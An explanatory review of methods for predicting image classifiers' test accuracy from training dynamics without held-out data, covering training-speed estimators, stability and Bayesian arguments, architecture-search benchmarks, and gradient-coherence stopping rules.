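# Predicting the Test Accuracy of Neural Networks from Their Training Dynamics, Without Held-Out Data

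## What is predicted, from what information, and how predictions are scored

The test accuracy of a neural network is the share of new examples, drawn from the same source as its training data, that it classifies correctly. Engineers normally measure it on labelled examples kept out of training. Research, most of it from the last ten years, tries to infer test accuracy without these held-out data, from how fast the network's errors shrank during training, whether different examples pushed its weights in the same direction, or what path the weights took. Most of the experiments use networks that classify images.

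### How a network trains

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. The smallest research networks have a few thousand weights, and larger ones have many millions.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its entry's sign therefore lowers the loss.

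Computing the gradient over all the training examples before every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent computes the average gradient on a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), takes a step, and moves on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), a collection of 15,625 small networks with full training logs, uses a typical recipe of 200 epochs with minibatches of 256 images. On 25,000 images, that makes 98 steps per epoch and nearly 20,000 steps in total. Hyperparameters are the settings people fix before training, such as the step size (or learning rate) and the minibatch size. The training dynamics are everything that software can record during training, such as losses, gradients, weights and predictions.

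Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data, so a network with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has a gap of 14 points. Training accuracy is easy to record, so a prediction of the gap also gives a prediction of the test accuracy. Much of the literature works with the gap, including the large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019).

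### What held-out data cost

Measuring accuracy on held-out data is hard to beat because it is simple and its sampling error shrinks as the held-out set grows. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, concede that it would probably be a very strong baseline for their task. They try something else mainly because they hope to learn how training works by finding which traces of it go with good accuracy.

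There are also practical reasons to avoid using held-out data, since labels can be scarce and the network cannot train on held-out examples. To compare architectures on a dataset with 50,000 labelled training images, Dong and Yang set aside 25,000 of them as a validation set, meaning held-out data used to make choices. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) is motivated by this problem.

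Labels can also be wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid online workers label each of the same 50,000 images, at a base rate of three cents for ten images, or about $450 in total before bonuses. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three was still wrong for 9.03% of the images. A validation set taken from such data has the same errors. *TPV* (2025) describes a practitioner who is adapting a trained network to a new dataset with mislabelled images and has to pick the best training recipe without any clean labels.

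Another reason to predict test accuracy is to save computing time. People often train hundreds or thousands of versions of a network with different hyperparameters, which is called a sweep. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) argues that large sweeps routinely use most of their computation on settings that were bound to fail within the first few epochs. Even when held-out labels are plentiful, the engineer needs a forecast early enough to avoid computing the rest of a bad run.

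### Why training accuracy does not answer the question

Training accuracy is the simplest substitute for test accuracy, but it can fail badly. To show this, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The labels then had no relation to the images, so nothing a network learned from them could help it classify a new image. They trained ordinary networks on this data without changing any hyperparameters.

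A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy whether the labels were true or random. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

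Networks with the same training accuracy can differ widely in test accuracy, even when they are trained on the true labels. In the same experiments, a plain network with three hidden layers also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 52.39%, about 33 points below Inception's.

The two Inception runs had the same architecture, number of weights and training accuracy, so no quantity that depends only on these can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues used this argument against several classical measures of how flexible a family of models is, and it works as a first check on any proposed signal. It does not rule out signals from the training record, because the two kinds of run reach 100% training accuracy in different ways. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the random-label test with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and again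 found test accuracy near chance. They also counted the epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy. By their fitted curve, as the dataset grows, the count falls towards about 10 with true labels and about 35 with random labels.

Real networks fall somewhere between learning and memorising. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a network trained only on correct labels. The experimenters gave every training image an extra, random label and trained a single added layer to predict that label from the network's internal features. The layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed when the network had its untrained starting weights, so the information that identified individual images must have come from training.

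### Three targets, and how to score them

Predicting accuracy can mean estimating the accuracy itself as a percentage, ranking several trained networks from best to worst, or deciding when to stop training a single network. With mislabelled data especially, accuracy on new examples can rise, peak and then fall as the network starts to fit the wrong labels. Early stopping means ending training at the estimated peak or going back to a version saved there.

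A signal can be perfect for one of these tasks and useless for another. The table shows four invented networks, with a signal computed from their training in the second column and a forecast of their accuracy in the third.

| Network | Signal | Forecast (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 55 | 85 |
| D | 10 | 60 | 90 |

The signal puts the networks in exactly the right order. Yet with the last column covered up, nobody could turn a signal of 3 into 85%. The forecast is in per cent, also has the order right, and is 30 points too low every time. The usual scores react to these faults in different ways:

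- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from -1 to 1. It is 0.71 for the signal, which rises unevenly, and a perfect 1 for the forecast.
- Rank correlation compares only the two orderings, again from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version takes every pair of networks and subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Signal and forecast both score 1 on either.
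- Mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast and truth, here 30 percentage points.
- R-squared is 1 minus the forecast's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. This forecast scores about -5.9.
- ROC-AUC suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a run will end in the better half. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

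In practice, a predictor can separate better runs from worse ones even when its accuracy estimates are far off. Naik and colleagues fitted a predictor to training runs on CIFAR-10 and applied it, without refitting, to runs of the same architecture on Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset of clothing pictures. Its estimates were off by 31.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for a predictor fitted on Fashion-MNIST itself. It still identified the runs in the better half with a ROC-AUC of 0.922.

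R-squared can make a predictor look more accurate than it is when the networks vary widely in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with one architecture, Naik and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.964 and a mean absolute error of 3.23 points. Always guessing the average would have given an error of 26.9 points, because their sweep deliberately included many runs close to failure. An error of three points is small enough to separate failed networks from successful ones, but too large to choose between two good networks whose accuracies differ by one point.

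Correlations depend on which networks are included. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted how often the separation of classes in a network's internal features jumped suddenly during training. More jumps went with lower accuracy, and a strong negative correlation is as useful as a positive one. Within CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation was -0.84 and the Spearman correlation was -0.78. Over all 75 runs on four benchmarks, the Pearson correlation weakened to -0.33 because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty.

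None of these scores quite suits early stopping, where the signal only has to peak at the right epoch. Its scale and its value for any other network do not matter. Hölzl and colleagues judge a stopping rule by comparing the test accuracy of the version of the network it picks with that of the version a validation set would have picked.

### What information the prediction uses

"Without held-out data" can mean several things, and the difference matters more than the phrase suggests.

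The strictest setting allows only one training run and its training data. Jiang and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a complexity measure, a quantity that should rise with the generalisation gap. The measure may depend on the trained model, the optimiser and the training data, but it cannot use a validation set. Quantities that meet this condition are called single-run signals. Some quantities presented as training signals do not meet it. Jithendrakumar compares the jump count with six alternatives computed from the same 75 experiment logs, but five of the six require test labels, including the epoch of best test accuracy and the fluctuation of the test-accuracy curve late in training.

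A looser setting adds other finished runs whose test accuracies are known. One can fit a model to these runs that predicts a new run's test accuracy from its training record. Naik and colleagues generated 23,788 runs to do this. They stress that their method uses only the run being predicted, which is true of the input at prediction time. But someone had to measure the earlier runs' accuracies on labelled test images, so the method does use held-out labels, though not for the run whose accuracy it predicts. It therefore helps an engineer running an expensive sweep much more than one who has no labels to hold out.

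In a third setting, the predictor can use unlabelled examples as well as the training data, since these are often easy to collect even when labels are hard to get. One method trains two networks on the same data from different random starting weights, runs both on the unlabelled images, and measures how often their predictions differ. Attri and Guth cite work from 2022 in which this disagreement rate closely tracked the error on new data. Their own networks trained on random labels are an extreme case that fits this pattern. For a given test image, the predicted class was spread evenly over the ten classes as the random start varied. Two such networks should therefore disagree on about nine images in ten, which matches their error rate.

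In the last setting, only the final weights are available, without the training data or any record of the run. Unterthiner and colleagues predict accuracy in this setting from simple statistics of the weights. They trained their predictors on thousands of other networks with known test accuracies, so their method also relies on held-out labels, again through the predictors' training data.

### The datasets and the networks

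CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same image format and number of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) has 70,000 greyscale pictures of fashion products, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.

The larger datasets come from ImageNet, the image collection used in the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The competition's version, ImageNet-1k, has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). Training on it takes a lot of computation, so researchers made smaller versions. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training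 images at 64 by 64 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. Dong and Yang made ImageNet-16-120 by keeping 120 classes and shrinking the images to 16 by 16 pixels. It has about 152,000 training images.

Two variants of CIFAR-10 test the effects of wrong labels and corrupted images. CIFAR-10-N replaces the training labels with ones that Wei and colleagues collected from paid online workers, three per image. Its versions range from the majority vote, with 9.03% of labels wrong, to a worst-case set, with 40.21% wrong, that uses a mistaken label wherever any of the three workers made a mistake. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C as one of its benchmarks. It applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, noise, frost and fog, at five strengths each, to the test images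 only. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is not test accuracy in the strict sense, because the corrupted images no longer come from the same source as the training images.

The simplest of these networks is the multilayer perceptron, which treats the image as a list of numbers and connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, so they respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes very deep versions trainable. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, and ResNet-101 has 101. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design that uses ideas from the vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and computes for each patch how much weight to give every other patch.

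Naik and colleagues train these networks from scratch for 15 epochs. Jithendrakumar instead starts from ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and adapts them to each new dataset, so the recorded dynamics cover only the last stretch of each network's training.

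## Training speed as a sign of generalisation

Networks that fit their training data quickly often do better on new data. The random-label experiments give one reason to expect this. True labels follow patterns that many images share, so a step that lowers the loss on one image tends to lower it on others. With random labels, a step on one image doesn't help with others in this way, and Attri and Guth's networks took longer to fit them.

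There are two theoretical arguments for a precise link between training speed and generalisation, one based on the stability of the training algorithm and the other on Bayesian statistics. Both are strongest for simple models. For ordinary networks, the best evidence comes from experiments on thousands of architectures.

### How much one example can matter

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, start from a property called uniform stability. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the trained model's expected loss on every possible test example by at most ε. The expectation averages over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples.

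Stability limits the generalisation gap. On average, a model does better on a training example than on a new one only because it trained on that example. Replacing the example with a new one changes the expected loss by at most ε, so the expected gap is also at most ε.

For stochastic gradient descent that uses one example per step, Hardt and colleagues proved that

ε ≤ (2L² / n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

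where n is the number of training examples, T is the number of steps and α₁ to α_T are the step sizes. The proof needs three assumptions about the loss as a function of the weights. It must be convex, so that it has no separate valleys. Its gradient must never be longer than L. The gradient must also change by at most β for each unit of distance between two settings of the weights, and no step size may exceed 2/β.

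The proof compares two runs on training sets that differ in one example. The runs start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order. They almost always draw an example that both sets contain, and under the assumptions such a step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL. The expected growth per step is at most 2αL/n. Adding this up over all steps, and multiplying by L to convert distance between weights into difference in loss, gives the formula.

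With a constant step size α and k epochs, the bound simplifies to 2L²αk. If L is 1 and α is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch, 0.2 after ten and 4 after 200. By then it is useless, because a ten-class network that guesses has a loss of about 2.3. The bound therefore gives a useful guarantee for a network that reaches a low training loss in a few epochs, if training stops there, but not for one that needs hundreds. Hardt and colleagues suggest designing architectures on which stochastic gradient descent reaches the desired error fastest.

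The loss of a neural network is not convex, so even steps on shared examples can drive the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues proved a weaker bound for this case, which holds for losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant. The runs stay identical until they first draw the differing example, which usually takes a good part of the first epoch, and the steps are small by then. The bound grows as T to the power 1 − 1/(βc + 1), where T is the total number of steps, so it grows as the square root of T when βc is 1.

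Neither bound helps much in comparing two networks trained for the same number of steps. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, list the part of each stability bound that depends on the path of training. In the convex bound, that part is only the sum of the step sizes, which is the same for two architectures on the same 200-epoch schedule, even if one reached a loss near zero at epoch 20 and the other at epoch 180. The bounds also hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels, so any schedule long enough for a network to memorise random labels must have a bound at least as large as the generalisation gap on those labels. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, calls the complexity measure behind these bounds vacuous after the first epoch.

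### Predicting each example before learning from it

The Bayesian argument does use the shape of the loss curve. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) starts from the marginal likelihood, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. A Bayesian model has a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights before any data arrive, and a rule that turns weights into probabilities for labels. The marginal likelihood is the probability the model gives to the whole training set, averaged over the prior.

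Call the training set D and its examples D₁ to Dₙ. The probability of two examples together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first: P(D₁, D₂) = P(D₁) × P(D₂ | D₁). Applying this rule again for each further example, and then taking logarithms, gives

log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + … + log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

Each term in the log marginal likelihood is the log probability that the model gives to an example after learning from only the earlier ones. The negative of each term is the cross-entropy loss on an unseen example. The negative log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of these losses, or the area under a learning curve.

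Suppose two models predict the labels of three examples in turn, training on each example after predicting it. The first model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Both start and finish at the same level, but the first improves after a single example. Its marginal likelihood, the product of its probabilities, is 0.36, and its summed log loss is 1.02. The slower model has a marginal likelihood of 0.225 and a summed log loss of 1.49.

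The identity holds for any Bayesian model, but its losses come from exact Bayesian updating, which engineers do not use to train networks. Lyle and colleagues proved a link to gradient descent for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their procedure draws random starting weights from the prior, trains to convergence on the examples so far, records the squared error on the next example, adds that example to the training set and trains again. On average, the recorded losses give a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The gap is the total amount by which the examples shift the posterior distribution over the weights, and averaging over several random starts narrows it.

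They extended the proof to neural networks in the limit of infinitely many units per layer, where a modified form of gradient descent behaves much as it does for a linear model. In this limit, their estimate correctly favoured a convolutional network over a fully connected one on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

The link between training speed and generalisation is a conjecture for networks of ordinary size trained with minibatches. Such a network takes one step per minibatch instead of training to convergence, and it sees every example many times. Lyle and colleagues suggest, by analogy, that the sum of minibatch losses measures how well learning from one minibatch carries over to the rest. In a handful of small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, they found that a lower sum correlated strongly with a lower test loss. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak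 because the networks were few and the dataset is easy.

Even the Bayesian half of the argument has critics. Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that the early terms of the sum count as much as the late ones, though only the late ones resemble a test of the trained model. Suppose one model has a loss of 6.0 on its first example and 0.1 on each of the next nine, for a total of 6.9, while another has a loss of 0.6 on all ten, for a total of 6.0. The sum favours the second model, but the first is the better choice for accurate predictions after training. Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) repeats a related objection to the phrase "training speed", noting that a model that takes more steps to converge can still have the higher marginal likelihood if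 it starts from a better first prediction. The primer describes the wider dispute over the marginal likelihood as far from settled.

### The first epoch is different

A simpler argument for estimating accuracy from the training loss needs no Bayesian model. During the first epoch, each minibatch's loss is recorded before the network trains on it, so the weights depend only on earlier minibatches. The recorded loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the network's loss on new data, as if the minibatch had been held out, even though the network then trains on it. The same is true of the recorded accuracy.

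Lyle's thesis splits the training loss on a minibatch, when the network first reaches it, into the loss under the starting weights plus the changes that all the earlier steps caused. Each change is the effect of learning from one set of images on the loss for a different set, which Lyle calls interference. In the first epoch, the training loss falls only when learning from some images lowers the loss on others.

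The training loss is a held-out measure only during the first epoch, because from the second epoch on the weights depend on the minibatches used to compute it. In a 200-epoch recipe, that is 0.5% of the steps. The network can also memorise its examples later in training, which drives the training loss towards zero regardless of the network's performance on new data.

Lyle argues that reusing training data adds little bias at first. In networks training on CIFAR-10, Lyle compared how much one minibatch step changes the loss on that same minibatch, on 5,000 other training images and on 5,000 held-out images. The loss changed far more on the minibatch itself than on the other two sets. The changes on those two sets were so similar, even after several epochs, that any difference was smaller than the noise between steps. The training loss also averages over a whole epoch of changing weights, whereas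 a validation score at the end of an epoch depends on one setting of the weights. Lyle attributes the success of summed training losses to their being much less noisy, though slightly biased.

### The Training Speed Estimator

Neural architecture search is the automated search for a good network design among thousands or billions of candidates. Training every candidate fully is too expensive, so the search needs a cheap estimate of how the candidates would rank. Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, propose the Training Speed Estimator (TSE) for this. They train each candidate for T epochs, often a small part of the full schedule, and add up the losses that training has computed anyway. If ℓ₁ to ℓ_T are the average minibatch losses in each epoch, then

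TSE = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

and a lower value predicts higher test accuracy. Two variants give the early epochs less influence. TSE-E adds up only the last E epochs. TSE-EMA multiplies each epoch's loss by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every epoch that has passed since.

The table shows two invented networks after five epochs.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | TSE | TSE-EMA (γ = 0.9) | TSE-E (E = 1) |
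|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.21 | 0.4 |
| Network B | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.00 | 0.7 |

Network B starts faster but then slows down, and A overtakes it after a bad start. TSE ranks B higher, as does TSE-EMA by a smaller margin, while TSE-E ranks A higher.

Ru and colleagues found that E = 1 worked best on every dataset and search space they tried. With that setting, TSE-E is the average training loss over the latest epoch. It still reflects speed, in that it measures how far each network has got by epoch T, but it is no longer an area under a curve, and the Bayesian derivation barely applies to it. They chose γ = 0.999, which by their formula gives the first of 100 epochs a weight of 0.91, so TSE-EMA is close to the plain sum.

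### Results on architecture search

The main tests date from 2021. Ru and colleagues compared the estimators on four families of architectures, by Spearman correlation with final test accuracy:

- 6,466 networks from NAS-Bench-201, which are all the distinct ones among its 15,625, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120.
- 5,000 small networks from DARTS, a search space with more than 10¹⁸ possible designs, and 150 larger ones under each of three training recipes, all on CIFAR-10.
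- 50,000 ResNets and ResNeXts on CIFAR-10. A ResNeXt is a ResNet that splits its blocks into parallel groups.
- 552 networks with random wiring, on Flowers102, a dataset of flower photographs.

Each method could use at most half of the full training schedule. Within that limit, TSE-E and TSE-EMA had higher rank correlations than all the alternatives in every search space and on every dataset. The alternatives included validation accuracy at the same epoch, the sum of validation losses, and a learning-curve model, which came closest but needed 100 fully trained networks before it could make predictions. The TSE variants remained competitive among only the best 1% of ResNets and ResNeXts, where the differences are small and matter most.

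Surprisingly, a sum of training losses predicts test accuracy better than a sum of validation losses. Ru and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Late in training, a network can classify more validation images correctly while assigning higher probability to its remaining mistakes, so its validation loss rises along with its accuracy. In one CIFAR-100 example, three networks with validation accuracies of 70%, 67% and 64% had training losses of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.69, which ranked them correctly, but the least accurate network had the lowest validation loss.

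They also tried the estimator on weight sharing, a shortcut in which one large network supplies the starting weights for all the candidates. Each candidate then trained for 100 more minibatches. The rank correlations with the accuracy that the same candidates reach when trained separately were as follows, averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10:

| Search space and method of training the large network | TSE | Summed validation loss | Validation accuracy |
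|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| NAS-Bench-201, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

TSE is never worse here, but the summed validation loss matches it in two rows. In those rows, the advantage over validation accuracy seems to come from summing losses, whether on training or validation images. On DARTS, even the best correlation is weak.

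The advantage also fades late in training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where many NAS-Bench-201 networks reach training losses near zero. The TSE-E ranking gets worse there after about epoch 150 of 200. On the harder ImageNet-16-120, no network's loss gets that low, and the ranking holds up. Ru and colleagues suggest fully training about ten networks, finding the first epoch at which any of them falls below a loss of 0.1, and using TSE only up to 90% of the way to that epoch.

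Later work tests early learning curves more often than TSE itself. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the summed training loss but leave it out of the 19 methods they compare. Their own method trains about 6% of the candidates briefly and uses the learning curves to correct a ranking computed before training. On DARTS, this raised the rank correlation from 0.470 to 0.516. The gain vanished (0.465) when they shuffled the curves between networks, so the curves did carry information. But these were validation accuracy curves, so the method uses held-out labels, and on DARTS it only matched a count of the weights. Naik and colleagues likewise feed early losses into a fitted model.

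Outside architecture search, *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) used the loss early in training to rank the orders in which a model can generate the steps of a calculation. On two tasks, the ranking agreed strongly with accuracy after retraining, but on a third the agreement was weak. The paper recommends the ranking only for screening candidate orders.

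### Scores computed before training starts

Some methods, often called zero-cost proxies, score an architecture without training it, using one or a few passes of data through the network at its random starting weights. SNIP and SynFlow, for example, come from research on pruning, which removes the weights a network can do without. Another score measures how differently the network responds to different input images. Because these scores use no training dynamics, they show how much of the ranking of architectures can be predicted before training.

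In the 2021 tests, SynFlow and the input-response score, both computed at initialisation, ranked NAS-Bench-201 networks well at the start of training, but TSE-E and TSE-EMA ranked them better after six or seven epochs. SynFlow's correlation with test accuracy was 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201 but below 0.2 on DARTS, where every initialisation score predicted test accuracy less well than the training loss on the first few minibatches.

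Yang and colleagues reran such scores in 2026 on the whole of NAS-Bench-201. Some of their rank correlations with test accuracy were:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.753 | 0.728 | 0.691 |
| SNIP | 0.614 | 0.619 | 0.539 |
| SynFlow | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.747 |
| AZ-NAS (combines four scores) | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.877 |

SynFlow barely improves on counting the weights. Newer combinations do much better on this benchmark, but Yang and colleagues found no single score that reliably beat the weight count both in search spaces where the wiring varies and in those where only the size varies. *InTrain* (2026) also found that a count of arithmetic operations stayed competitive. *ZAPS* (2026) reports correlations from -0.27 to 0.78 for 13 scores on NAS-Bench-201 and CIFAR-10. According to *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response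 Correlation* (2025), SNIP and three other scores correlate positively with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 but negatively on the larger NAS-Bench-101. A user who did not know the sign had changed would favour the worse networks.

A high rank correlation over a whole search space can also be a poor guide to which networks a search would choose. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examined, for each of 13 initialisation scores, a search that trains the score's top 100 networks and keeps the best. Ranking the scores by Spearman correlation agreed only weakly with ranking them by how much accuracy the search lost (a Kendall correlation of 0.22). Ranking them by how many of their top 100 were truly among the best agreed far better (0.79). The same caution applies to the Spearman results for TSE, although Ru and colleagues also checked the networks it picks. With weights shared by the RandNAS method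 on NAS-Bench-201, TSE's top ten averaged 92.67% test accuracy, against 91.47% for the top ten by validation accuracy.

### The training settings have to match

Ru and colleagues compared only networks trained with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, minibatch size and regularisation. They used three training recipes in the DARTS tests, but compared each network only with others trained with the same recipe. They leave comparisons across different hyperparameters to future work. They also say that TSE is "not meant to replace" validation accuracy at the end of training, which they call the gold standard.

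Regularisation means any change to training intended to improve accuracy on new data, and it often raises the training loss. With label smoothing, for example, the target probabilities might be 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the nine others, instead of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The cross-entropy against the smoothed targets is lowest, at 0.50, when the network predicts them exactly, whereas a network trained on ordinary labels can reach a loss close to zero. TSE-E will therefore rank any well-fitted network trained on ordinary labels above any network trained on smoothed ones, even when smoothing has improved test accuracy.

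Data augmentation has a similar effect. Random crops, flips and erased patches give the network a new version of each photograph in every epoch, so it cannot simply memorise exact pixels. It fits these harder images more slowly and often ends up more accurate on ordinary ones. Augmentation also weakens the first-epoch argument, since the recorded loss then estimates performance on new augmented images rather than ordinary ones. Ru and colleagues trained all their larger DARTS networks with erased patches and random removal of connections, and TSE-E still ranked them well because both techniques were applied equally to every network.

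The two theories disagree about dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Hardt and colleagues proved that both tighten their stability bounds, which counts in a network's favour, but both raise the summed training loss, and so count against the network, whenever they slow down fitting. Lyle accepts this limitation, writing in the thesis that the relationship between speed and generalisation breaks down under dropout or weight regularisation. Lyle adds that speed may also be a poor guide to choosing an optimiser or its hyperparameters, because these can change how far each step lowers the loss on its own minibatch without changing how well the learning carries over to other minibatches. The large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, which did vary such settings, also measured the speed of optimisation.

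## Conflict among training examples as a signal to stop

Training is fast when a step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on others. The gradients of individual examples show this more directly than the loss curve, since each gives the direction in which that example would move the weights. Several stopping rules are based on the idea that a network learns patterns that carry over to new data while its examples' gradients agree, and starts to memorise once they conflict. The rules look for that turning point using only the training data, so the network can train on every labelled example.

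### Two examples that agree, and two that conflict

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its loss is (0.8, 0.6) on one training example and (0.6, 0.8) on another. Both gradients have length 1 and point in nearly the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first example alone lowers that example's loss by about 0.1. It lowers the second example's loss by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.096. The step helps the second example almost as much as the first, and it would probably help a new example of the same kind about as much.

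If the second gradient is reversed to (-0.6, -0.8), the same step on the first example raises the second one's loss by 0.096. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat and another labelled "truck" could produce such a pair of gradients. A step along their average gradient, (0.1, -0.1), lowers each loss by only 0.002, compared with 0.098 when the gradients agreed. To fit both examples, the network has to find other weights that respond to a detail found in only one of the images, which is memorisation.

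Averaging gradients over many examples favours the patterns those examples share. Suppose each of 100 examples has a gradient of 1 for a weight common to all of them and a gradient of 1 for a private weight that affects no other example. In the average gradient, the common weight has an entry of 1 and each private weight has an entry of 0.01, so the common weight moves 100 times as fast. Once the network has learned the common pattern, the common weight's entry shrinks towards zero, and the private entries make up most of the remaining gradient. Satrajit Chatterjee proposed an explanation of this kind, the coherent gradients hypothesis, in 2020.

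Gradient coherence is the degree to which the gradients of different examples point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0.96 for the first pair above and -0.96 for the second. Computing it for all pairs is impractical, since 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs and each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. The four rules below replace the pairwise cosine with quantities that take less computation.

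### Stopping when the gradient is mostly noise

*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposes an evidence-based criterion that stops training when the training gradient is no larger than sampling error alone would produce. Because the training set is only a sample, its gradient differs from the true gradient, the one over all possible data. At the weights that are best for new data, the true gradient is zero but the training gradient usually is not, and following it further fits peculiarities of the sample.

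For each weight k, the method computes the average gradient gₖ over the M training examples and the variance vₖ of the gradient from one example to another. The sampling variance of the average is vₖ/M. If the true gradient were zero, gₖ² would therefore be about vₖ/M, and the ratio M gₖ²/vₖ would be about 1. The rule averages this ratio over all D weights and stops when

1 − (1/D) × (M g₁²/v₁ + … + M g_D²/v_D) > 0

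that is, when the average ratio falls below 1. Suppose that, over 100 examples, the gradients for one weight have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The sampling error of the mean is 0.2, and the ratio is 6.25, so training should go on. If the mean later falls to 0.1 while the spread stays the same, the ratio is 0.25 and the rule votes to stop. Conflict among the examples enters through the variance, since the more the examples disagree, the larger the average gradient must be to count as a real signal.

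In minibatch training, the criterion uses the minibatch gradient instead of the full gradient and the minibatch size instead of M. Mahsereci and colleagues also smooth the criterion over many steps and average it separately for each layer, because layers converge at different speeds. Computing the variances adds about 25% to the computation needed for each gradient.

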